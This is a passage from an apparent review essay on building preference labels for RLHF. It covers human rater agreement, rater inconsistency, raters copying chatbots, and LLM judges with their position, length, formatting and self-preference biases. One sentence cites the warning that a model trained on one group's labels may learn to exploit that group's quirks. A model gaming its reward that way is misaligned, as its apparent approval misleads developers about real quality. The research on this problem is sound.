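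AlpacaFarm gave raters four options, "better" and "slightly better" for each response, with no tie. About 18 percent of the labels were "slightly better", and some pairs differed only in punctuation. The guidelines asked raters to use the "slightly" options as rarely as possible, so 18 percent probably understates the share of close pairs. AlpacaFarm treated slight and clear preferences alike in training, while Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference.

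Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having raters rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of nine outputs gives labels for 36 pairs, but the labels are not independent, because a rater who misreads one output may mislabel all eight pairs that contain it.

How strongly raters express a preference can also depend on which company supplies them. In HelpSteer3, one company's raters mostly chose "better" for one response or the other, while another company's raters mostly chose labels near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may train its raters to be decisive. But the second company's raters worked on the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, so the models' responses may have differed less.

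Most teams can afford only a few labels per pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, but drew 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. On pairs with enough labels, the majority of three labels matched the researchers' choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single label. The researchers still preferred to spend most of their budget on labeling new pairs.

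Developers audit the work while raters are labelling. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters their disagreements, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether raters' standards were drifting, they also kept including comparisons between one baseline model's summaries and human-written ones. The share of these comparisons in which raters preferred the human version stayed roughly constant. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, at least two people reviewed each annotation. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often criticised the first one's work, and the first could reply.

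The last step is to combine the labels. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three closest to one another, and averaged them. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. They report agreement of 0.89 by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Filtering raises that figure above the level of agreement between independent raters. Five coin tosses always include at least three that match, so keeping the closest three of five two-way labels would produce perfect agreement even if the labels were random. The effect is smaller in HelpSteer3, which has a six-point scale and sometimes only three raters per pair, but it is probably still large. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a weighted kappa of 0.389 for preference pairs from HelpSteer2 with three to five raters each, while Wang and colleagues list 0.878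 for the filtered version.

Filtering labels does not necessarily improve training. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better to include than omit, and that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help.

### Agreement in the early studies

The early studies measured agreement between different groups on different kinds of pairs:

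| Study | Who labelled the pairs | Type of output | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired raters and researchers | Summaries from one model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of researchers | Summaries from one model | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of hired raters | Summaries in the training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Pairs of screened raters | Responses to varied instructions | 72.6% |
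| Ouyang and colleagues | Pairs of unscreened raters | Responses to varied instructions | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers and researchers | Chatbot replies | About 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | One rater and the majority of three others | Random pairs of responses | 66% |

When comparing hired raters with researchers, Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, which makes agreement look higher. The researchers agreed with one another slightly less often than with the hired raters, though the margins of error (4 and 2 points respectively) overlap, so these results are not evidence that researchers are more consistent than well-trained raters. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65 percent on two samples from one policy to about 80 percent when one of the summaries was human-written, as one would expect if two samples from one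 policy are closer in quality. It reached about 95 percent when the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other.

Screening did not raise agreement among raters for Ouyang and colleagues, but their test was meant to measure sensitivity to harm and to other people's preferences, not agreement. They also checked whether their reward models had learned the quirks of particular raters by dividing the raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the labels of new raters 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose labels they had trained on. Most of what the models had learned therefore carried over to other people, though it could include biases that all the raters shared.

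Bai and colleagues called their own agreement rate poor. They had not selected raters for agreement, had largely let raters define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and had used open-ended conversations. Any of these choices could explain the low rate.

These studies mostly used comparisons. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether comparisons were better than scores. Language models wrote replies to worries about vaccines, and each reply had to build on an opinion the reader already held. A reply about side effects, for instance, might appeal to the reader's support for the military. The researchers randomly assigned raters either to compare two replies, with "equal" as an option, or to score each reply from 1 to 5.

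Raters who compared replies agreed on 57.3 percent of labels, and those who scored each reply separately agreed on 44.2 percent. Scoring also produced more ties, on 19.5 percent of pairs compared with 8.5 percent, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) is about 0.26 for comparing and 0.13 for scoring, assuming that the first and second replies win equally often and that the 44.2 percent refers to the rankings the scores imply. Comparing was still clearly better, but neither format produced much agreement beyond chance on this task.

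### Do raters have preferences to report?

The main objection to human labels comes from *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers work hard on combining people's preferences without first checking that people's answers express preferences at all. The paper draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times.

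A rater's answer may not reflect a genuine preference. A rater with no preference may answer only because the task demands it, which is called a non-attitude. A rater may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. Sometimes the answer is a measurement artifact, for example because the rater misread the response. A genuine preference should stay much the same when the rater is asked an equivalent question.

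Their diagnostics therefore ask the same rater equivalent questions and count how often the answers match. For questions repeated at different times, the score for rater $a$ is

$$\text{Temp}_a=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,t_1)=r_a(x,t_2)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x,t)$ is the rater's answer to item $x$ at time $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A rater who guesses between two outputs will score about 0.5. Developers can use the same formula to compare a rater's answers to two wordings of a question, or to the same two outputs shown in opposite orders. They can also check whether a rater takes similar positions on different items about the same value.

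Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two datasets of human scores from 0 to 100. PRISM contains scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms for how harmful prompts are. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

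PluriHarms examined prompts that made the same request in different words. Scores from the same rater differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Purely random errors would not push the average in one direction. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

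The 57 percent figure for non-attitudes covers only the 44 inconsistent cases, not all labels. The researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which helps explain why they counted every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude.

Consistent raters aren't necessarily right, either. Someone who gives every prompt 100 passes any test of consistency, and anyone who gives scores near the top of the scale has little room to vary. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

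The data are also scores rather than preference labels. A rater who scores an answer 87 and later 54 might still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters' preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better than the other. Their objection applies most strongly to questions about values and to hard pairs, where a rater may have no preference to report.

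### Better questions and better raters

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that developers can fix much of this by asking clearer questions and hiring better raters. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, 70 full-time raters at first disagreed with the researchers about what made an answer harmless, especially on subjects such as gun control. The researchers decided their criteria were too simple and revised them, and agreement rose by about 15 percent. Over two months, it rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent.

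Stureborg and colleagues also raised agreement from 57.3 percent to 73.2 percent in a second round, for which they invited back only the 8 percent of raters who had done best on the tutorial. But they also raised pay, added bonuses and gave regular feedback, and stronger models wrote many of the new replies, so the selection of raters may explain only part of the gain.

The other possible remedy is to use expert raters. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about 10 points above the previous best. This is encouraging, but expertise may not explain the whole gain, because the dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor. To isolate the value of expertise, researchers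 would need to have specialists and crowdworkers label the same pairs, then compare the models trained on each set of labels.

Instructions may also reduce the influence of style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes instructing raters to focus on substance. A language model classified the raters' written reasons and found that only 5.9 percent mentioned style. However, people don't always know or admit what influenced them. The AlpacaFarm raters, who worked under looser guidelines, preferred the longer output 62 percent of the time and outputs with lists 69 percent of the time. Some of those outputs may have been better, but a rater who chose one for its length could easily have described it as more complete.

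Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that recruitment alone can solve the problem. They report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. If so, developers cannot identify inconsistent raters in advance, but they can find them by repeating some questions, and even a few repeats would be informative.

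Higher agreement after training doesn't necessarily mean that raters' judgment has improved. Two months of feedback may help raters notice things they had missed, or it may teach them to apply the researchers' rules. The difference hardly matters for code or factual summaries, because the rules describe something that raters can get right. But when raters judge an answer about gun control, high agreement after training shows that they have learned a policy. Their labels may be good for enforcing that policy, but they are no longer direct evidence of what people want, which was the main reason for using human raters.

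### When raters have different values

People can also disagree because their settled preferences differ. A chatbot in PRISM declined to take a side when asked whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. One reader may find that response balanced and another evasive without either being mistaken.

The usual ways of cleaning data tend to hide such disagreements. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which raters differed widely because they judged that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This removes mistakes, but also the pairs that would show a developer where people's values conflict. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that aiming for maximum agreement can leave a dataset with comparisons from which a model learns only superficial lessons.

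A majority vote keeps the pair but makes the label depend on which raters happened to see it. If 60 percent of people prefer the balanced answer and 40 percent prefer a direct one, a random panel of three will choose the direct one 35 percent of the time. The makeup of the whole pool matters too. Of the 21 raters who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, about 45 percent were American, 30 percent were Filipino and none were 60 or older. The pool's makeup may make little difference when raters compare summaries of Reddit posts, but it could matter a great deal when they compare advice about religion or family.

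Some apparent conflicts over values are differences in how raters interpret the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because each rater will answer consistently. Interviews can reveal it, and so might the short written reasons that Wang and colleagues collected with each label. Clearer instructions can resolve these differences in interpretation, but not differences in values.

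The choice of raters also affects evaluation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, warn that a model trained on one group's labels may have learned only to exploit that group's quirks. If the same group then judges the finished model, its approval shows only that training matched those raters, whose judgments may differ from what the developers care about.

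### Outputs that raters cannot check

Raters can only reward qualities they notice. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred responses with broken links, even though they could have found the error with one click.

Dubois and colleagues estimated that comparing a pair would usually take no more than a minute, which leaves raters little time for research. After training on the human labels, their model answered the question "Who made Berlin?" with a fluent history of the city that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, a chancellor of Germany, its mayor. The researchers noted that longer responses won more approval, but that it was unclear whether the models had become more accurate.

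A rater may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants, one at a time. Each person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others' scores, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58. When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, they tended to side with o3 and suggested that the crowdworkers might have lacked knowledge or time. The researchers were not neutral, since their benchmark relied on model judges, but the result casts doubt on using untrained raters as the standard for specialised questions.

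Better procedures can help with some of these errors. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the web. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down their interpretation of a summary before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have overlooked after reading the post. Neither method would help much with an answer the rater lacks the expertise to follow.

### Raters who secretly use language models

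Wang and colleagues banned their raters from using language models. If a rater pastes both outputs into a chatbot and copies its choice, the model's label is recorded as a human one, and the developer can't use it as an independent check on model judges. The ban covered more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, but the ban alone isn't evidence of how many obeyed it.

Raters who copy a chatbot's answers can make the labels look more reliable by raising agreement. Suppose raters and a popular chatbot each pick the better output 70 percent of the time and err independently. Two honest raters then agree on 58 percent of pairs. If half of all raters copy the chatbot, agreement rises to 68.5 percent, but the labels are no more accurate.

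Common audits may miss raters who copy a chatbot's choices, or even reward them. Dubois and colleagues dropped a rater who agreed with GPT-4 on only about half of the pairs, as someone guessing would. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but a rater who copied GPT-4 would pass easily. Asking raters to explain their choices offers little protection, since a chatbot can write the explanations too. A better check would be to include pairs on which popular chatbots reliably choose the wrong output and careful people do not.

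## The case for model judges

A developer who suspects that raters are copying a chatbot's choices could ask the chatbot for the labels directly. The developer would then know which model made each choice and under what instructions, and could check the model's choices against people's.

A capable model used as a judge can apply the same written criteria to every pair in a dataset, however large, and on many tasks it matches people's choices about as often as people match each other's. The criteria are also easy to change. The raters for BeaverTails took two months to apply revised criteria consistently. With a model judge, the researchers could have edited the prompt and relabelled the whole dataset.

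A model judge can be useful without knowing better than people what they want. If it agrees with human raters as often as another person would, it is roughly as useful as one more rater, provided its disagreements with them don't mostly favor the same kind of answer. If they do, for example by favoring longer answers, the judge adds a systematic error to its labels.

### Origins

Anthropic's researchers introduced the approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, named after the written list of principles that the model applies. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, credit it as the first use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Constitutional AI's reward model learned from both human and model labels, so the results did not show how the two compared.

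In 2023, the MT-Bench benchmark helped make model judges a standard way of evaluating chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with the benchmark's human choices between pairs of chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, according to *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026).

Lee and colleagues at Google then compared human and model labels for the same pairs, which Constitutional AI had not done. They relabelled human-labelled pairs with PaLM 2, a Google model, and trained policies on each set of labels. Human evaluators liked the resulting policies about equally on two of the three tasks.

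### How a judge produces a label

Lee and colleagues' prompt first describes the task and may give a few solved examples. It then presents the text and the two outputs to compare, and ends with words such as "Preferred Response=". The next token is the judge's answer. In the egg example, the prompt would contain the question, the six-minute answer marked A and the twelve-minute answer marked B.

The developer can let the judge write its verdict, or can read the probabilities that the judge gives to the two possible answers. Suppose it gives 67 percent to "A", 17 percent to "B" and the rest to other tokens, such as "Both". Dropping the rest leaves

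$$t=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}=\frac{0.67}{0.67+0.17}=0.80$$

This $t$ can serve directly as a soft label. Lee and colleagues used "1" and "2" instead of letters and trained their reward model on the resulting probabilities. Soft labels keep the judge's confidence, which a one-word verdict discards, but that confidence can be almost as high when the judge is wrong as when it is right.

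A judge can also reason before it answers. The developer asks it to explain which output is better, adds the explanation to the prompt, and then reads the answer token. With the simplest instructions, this raised PaLM 2's agreement with people from 76.1 to 77.5 percent on summaries, from 67.8 to 69.1 percent on helpful replies and from 69.4 to 70.6 percent on harmless ones.

However, reasoning can make the soft label less informative. An explanation usually ends by favoring one output, so the judge often gives that output nearly all the probability, even when the choice is uncertain. Sampling several explanations and averaging the probabilities should restore some of the uncertainty, but when Lee and colleagues tried this, agreement with people fell.

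More detailed instructions made little difference. They raised PaLM 2's agreement with people by 1.3 points on summaries and had mixed effects on the other tasks. Adding eight solved examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. Soumik gave five judges a rubric with five criteria, and their agreement with people on MT-Bench changed by −1 to +2 points.

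These results weaken one part of the case for model judges. If agreement hardly depends on the criteria in the prompt, the judges may be applying a general standard of quality that happens to match the raters'. That is good enough for judging ordinary helpfulness, but not for a developer with unusual criteria. A direct test would be to give the judge criteria that conflict with its usual preferences, such as favoring the plainest answer, and see whether its labels change.

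### Running both orders

Judges may favor whichever output comes first, so developers often run each comparison twice with the order reversed. Suppose the judge gives the six-minute egg answer a probability of 0.80 when it appears first and 0.45 when it appears second. (In the second prompt, that answer is marked B, so 0.45 is the probability of "B".) The average is

$$t=\frac{0.80+0.45}{2}=0.625$$

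The six-minute answer is still preferred, but only narrowly. Used as a soft label, 0.625 trains the two scores toward a difference of 0.51. The label from the first order alone would have trained them toward a difference of 1.39, and the label from the second toward −0.20, which favors the twelve-minute answer.

The two numbers also give an estimate of the position bias. Assume that coming first adds a fixed amount $b$ to the logarithm of the odds and that the true difference between the outputs is $d$:

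$$d+b=\log\frac{0.80}{0.20}=1.39,\qquad d-b=\log\frac{0.45}{0.55}=-0.20$$

Then $d$ is 0.59 and $b$ is 0.79. A judge with that much position bias would choose the first of two equally good outputs 69 percent of the time. The value of $d$ corresponds to a probability of 0.64, which is close to the simple average of 0.625.

A cruder rule is to declare a tie if the judge's verdicts differ between the two orders. This works even when the judge returns only a written verdict. Here the judge chose the six-minute answer in one order and the twelve-minute answer in the other, so the pair would become a tie. The rule ignores the judge's much higher confidence the first time.

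### Comparisons or separate scores

Instead of comparing two outputs, a judge can score each one alone, and the label goes to the output with the higher score. If the judge gives only whole numbers, many pairs will tie. Lee and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the probability of every score from 1 to 10:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If a judge gives an answer a 20 percent chance of scoring 6, a 50 percent chance of scoring 7 and a 30 percent chance of scoring 8, the answer's weighted average score is 7.1. Another answer whose most likely score is also 7 could average 6.8, so the first would be preferred. Lee and colleagues used these scores as rewards during training, without first building a reward model, but the scores can also produce preference labels.

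Scoring each output separately takes fewer prompts than comparing pairs when there are many outputs. Four outputs take 4 prompts to score and 12 to compare in every pair and both orders, and nine outputs take 9 and 72. A judge that sees one output at a time also can't favor one position. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* scored each response in its own prompt for this reason. It used metrics with only two or a few levels because judges and experts were expected to agree more closely on those.

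Scoring two answers separately and comparing them side by side can give contradictory results. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that give one answer a higher score but choose the other when they see both. Separate scores depend on how consistently the judge uses the scale, while comparisons can exaggerate small differences in style, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* argued. A developer who runs both methods could treat a contradiction as a sign that the pair is hard to judge.

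### Panels and trained judges

A panel combines the choices of several judges. Like a majority vote among human raters, it works best when the judges' errors are independent, which is unlikely for language models trained on much of the same text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge. Soumik cites another study in which adding perspectives amplified some biases.

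Model judges can disagree widely even when each is run carefully. *MindTailor* compares its support chatbot with a simpler baseline using three judges from different developers, each run three times with the responses in each order. When both systems were built on Qwen2.5-14B, the chatbot won 75 percent of comparisons according to GPT-4o-mini, 56 percent according to DeepSeek V4 Flash and 73 percent according to GLM-4.5-Air. When both were built on Gemma 4, the figures were 62, 83 and 86 percent respectively.

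GPT-4o-mini was therefore the most favorable judge in one comparison and the least favorable in the other, so adjusting for how favorable each judge is overall would not remove the disagreement. These judges were evaluating finished systems, but training labels would depend on the choice of judge in the same way.

Another option is to train a model specifically for judging. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in three stages on about 16,000 examples. The model first learned to imitate judgments that followed an explicit rubric. They then used DPO on pairs of judgments about the same answers, to discourage the judge from changing its verdict when only the order, length or formatting changed. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for giving separate scores that were consistent with its comparisons.

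On a test set with human labels, agreement rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model nine times the size, reached 72.8 percent. The larger model was slightly ahead on another test set, at 79.6 percent to 78.8, so a small trained judge can compete with a much larger model but won't always beat it. Leaving out the DPO stage, which trained the judge against bias, lowered agreement on the human-labelled set by only 1.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on that stage, although a judge can become less biased without agreeing with people much more often.

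### Practice in 2026

LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models, is a well-documented recent example. Its developers built their pairs from a judge's scores and required a minimum gap in score for helpfulness data. This requirement probably removed many of the pairs that were hardest for the judge to order.

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) report that after pretraining they trained the models on example answers and then with DPO, using no reinforcement learning. The judge's labels therefore trained the policy directly, with no reward model in between to smooth out mistakes.

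Licensing as well as quality limited the team's choice of judge. The team built training data only with models under open-source licences, which ruled out OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones, and Llama's licence sets conditions on models trained with its outputs. The team also rejected other people's datasets if they were built partly with a disallowed model, even if the datasets themselves had permissive licences. A developer may therefore not be allowed to use the judge that agrees best with people.

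Much less is known about commercial models. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of many leading models don't disclose their full development process. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of a model's preference labels came from model judges, or how often anyone checked those labels against human judgments.

### How often judges match people

Lee and colleagues report that PaLM 2 matched people's choices on 78 percent of summary pairs, compared with 73 to 77 percent agreement between people. The comparison is biased in the model's favor because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, while the figures for people come from the wider dataset.

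Their results on helpful replies are a fairer test because they did not filter those pairs by confidence. PaLM 2 matched the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers 69 percent of the time, while Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63 percent of comparisons. The samples differ, but the judge seems to have predicted the crowdworkers' choices at least as well as the researchers did. Agreement depended heavily on the judge's size. On summaries, it fell from 78 percent with the largest version of PaLM 2 to 74 percent with a smaller one and 63 percent with the smallest.

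Soumik ran five newer model judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons in 2025. With a simple prompt, they agreed with people on 58 to 66 percent, compared with the 80 percent reported in 2023. Most of the difference comes from ties. People declared a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, but four of the judges each declared 17 or fewer, and Soumik counted a missed tie as an error.

On the 303 pairs where people chose a winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have picked the same one at least 83 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at least 78 percent. These minimums assume that whenever a judge declared a tie, people had too. The judges were therefore good at finding the better output when people saw a difference, but they also chose winners where people saw none.

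Small judges can do far worse. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score every time on 97 percent of answers, and Qwen did so on 92 percent. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine human raters.

Noise in the human scores can't explain their weak correlation with LLaMA's, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. A constant excess wouldn't affect preference labels, since it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but the weak correlation means that many pairs would be ranked in the wrong order. The answers came from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, so the results may not apply to the more fluent outputs of a modern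 policy.

A study of legal reasoning used larger and newer judges but did not settle the question. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then scored how thoroughly the analyses covered each step of the legal test, using the court's own reasoning as a reference. The human evaluation covered 22 cases.

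The judges agreed with each other much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works with graded scores, was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the students. Yet each judge's scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

That conclusion may be too strong. The students' alpha is low partly because nearly all their scores were near the top of the scale. 87 percent of the scores they gave the same item were within a point of each other. If alpha is a fair estimate of how reliable one student's scores are, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a judge whose scores matched the true quality exactly would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not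 so far below this limit, but Claude's 0.16 is far below it.

The pattern also didn't hold for conciseness, where the judges agreed with each other no more than the students did. The judges and students ranked the three prompts used to produce the analyses in the same order.

Worryingly, the students and the model judges still criticised different steps. The students found the most serious weaknesses in the last step, deciding whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three prompts, the model judges gave their lowest scores to the step before it. In one case, the court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies sent to prisoners, a practical point that GPT-5.4 missed. If model judges are too generous on the step that requires this kind of practical sense, averaging several of them won't help.

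### Position

Soumik tested for bias with pairs in which a fair judge should see no difference in quality. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the output with a particular feature, minus the share on which it chose the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge chose the output with the feature every time.

When both outputs were the same text, the judges' preference for the first position never exceeded 0.04. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in these models. But identical texts are an easy case, because the judge can notice that they match and declare a tie. Position could still matter for outputs that are close in quality but worded differently.

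Soumik's MT-Bench results suggest that the order of the two outputs affects a model judge's verdict. Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points, so each judge had changed its verdict on many pairs when only the order changed. Brocai and Becker's smaller judges had much stronger position bias, and Lee and colleagues also found the bias more common in smaller models.

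The best-tested remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders, but the results depend on how conflicting verdicts are handled. Counting them as ties raised agreement with people by 1 to 5 points on MT-Bench. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one output is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Every tie counts as an error on LLMBar, so the rule discarded correct verdicts.

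A developer labelling training data can instead drop the conflicting pairs, which loses some labels but doesn't add wrong ones. Averaging the probabilities would keep more pairs, but Soumik did not test this because the judges returned only written verdicts.

On MT-Bench, three of the five judges did better with both orders, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning than with the reversed order alone. Agreement rose from 58 to 69.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5 to 71 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest figure in the study. Compared with reversing the order alone, the combination reduced Claude's ties from 131 to 50, which Soumik attributes to steadier verdicts, but the other four judges had as many ties or more. On LLMBar, reasoning worked better without the reversed order and raised Claude's agreement from 74 to 87 percent.

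### Length

For the length test, Soumik used 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had tried to expand a short answer without adding new facts. The longer versions averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. The table gives the results alongside those for markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type:

| Judge | Preference for longer text | Preference for markdown | Chose markdown in the comparison with people |
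|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Two human annotators | not tested | not tested | 57% |

Length bias varied among the judges. Llama and the two Gemini models favored padding, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the short version. All five usually preferred the longer answer when its extra length was useful. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40 percent of its length, and the judges chose the complete version 88 to 100 percent of the time.

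No human raters compared the padded answers, so the test doesn't show how far the judges differ from people. The AlpacaFarm raters chose the longer output 62 percent of the time, which would be a score of +0.24, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their pairs differed in content as well as length, but human labels can also have a length bias.

Soumik found no prompt that reduced length bias in every judge. Asking for reasoning made the bias worse in some judges, and moved GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. A developer can instead drop pairs whose answers differ widely in length, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. The judge is still biased, but the bias has less effect on the labels. This filtering also discards pairs in which the longer answer was better.

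### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect of the biases Soumik measured. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer in markdown over the same content in plain prose. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, which ruled out position as the cause.

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, so a preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. Soumik therefore asked two people to choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time, while four of the judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. GPT-4o's rate was within 3 points of the human rate.

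This is weak evidence for a general claim about human taste. One of the two annotators was Soumik, the two agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, and their combined figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. The gaps for Claude and the two Gemini models are too large for that uncertainty to explain. Llama's 17-point gap could be due to chance, since the judge's figure is based on 30 verdicts and has its own margin of error.

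The preference also varied by subject. In the simple-prompt condition, Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but favored neither format overall in creative writing. Soumik suggests judges may be responding to a real advantage of markdown in technical answers. With only 30 pairs across five subjects, the human study is too small to check this.

Having the judge reason before giving its verdict reduced the bias most consistently, but only partially. It lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The combined prompt that did well on MT-Bench raised Claude's score to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often overall while becoming slightly more biased toward one feature.

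Soumik also recommends putting both outputs in the same format before judging, but did not test this. It should work well when formatting is irrelevant. But if the developer wants the labels to teach the policy when a list or a code block is useful, the judge needs to see the original formatting.

### A judge's own outputs

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research showing that judges recognize and favor their own text, and later work that links this preference partly to how familiar the text is. In a random pair, both outputs come from the same policy, so a judge can't choose between them by favoring one model's work. It could still prefer the more familiar wording, and training might then reward predictable answers. When the outputs come from a pool of models, favoring one model can directly affect the labels.

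A judge's preference for its own family's answers is hard to measure, because those answers may really be better. *Screening* dealt with this by using a control judge. The study fine-tuned two small models from different families to coach dental hygiene students, and checked whether a judge related to one of them favored it by more than the control did. No judge met the study's criterion for bias. That is mildly reassuring, but no dental expert had graded the outputs, and two models are a narrow test.

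Raina and colleagues had a similar concern about using GPT-5.5 to score text by GPT-5.4. On average, GPT-5.5's scores were within 0.01 points of the students' for both thoroughness and conciseness. DeepSeek, which is unrelated to GPT-5.4, scored conciseness 0.44 points higher than the students did. GPT-5.5 therefore didn't give GPT-5.4's text unusually high scores, but it might still favor that text if it scores other models' text more strictly than the students would. Testing this would require GPT-5.5 to score analyses of the same cases by other developers' models.

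The usual precaution is to include judges from other developers, as Raina and colleagues did. Neither study measured how much bias this removes. In preference labelling, a judge from another developer may still favor the policy's text if both models learned to write from similar data.

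## The case for using the model's attention

Human raters and model judges both evaluate finished outputs. A developer can also look at the attention weights the policy computed while generating an output. A language model computes these weights at every step, and they determine how much it draws on each part of its input. If a question is about one photograph and the model drew mainly on another, its answer is probably wrong, and a developer can find this out without a human rater or model judge.

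### Attention weights and the attention ratio

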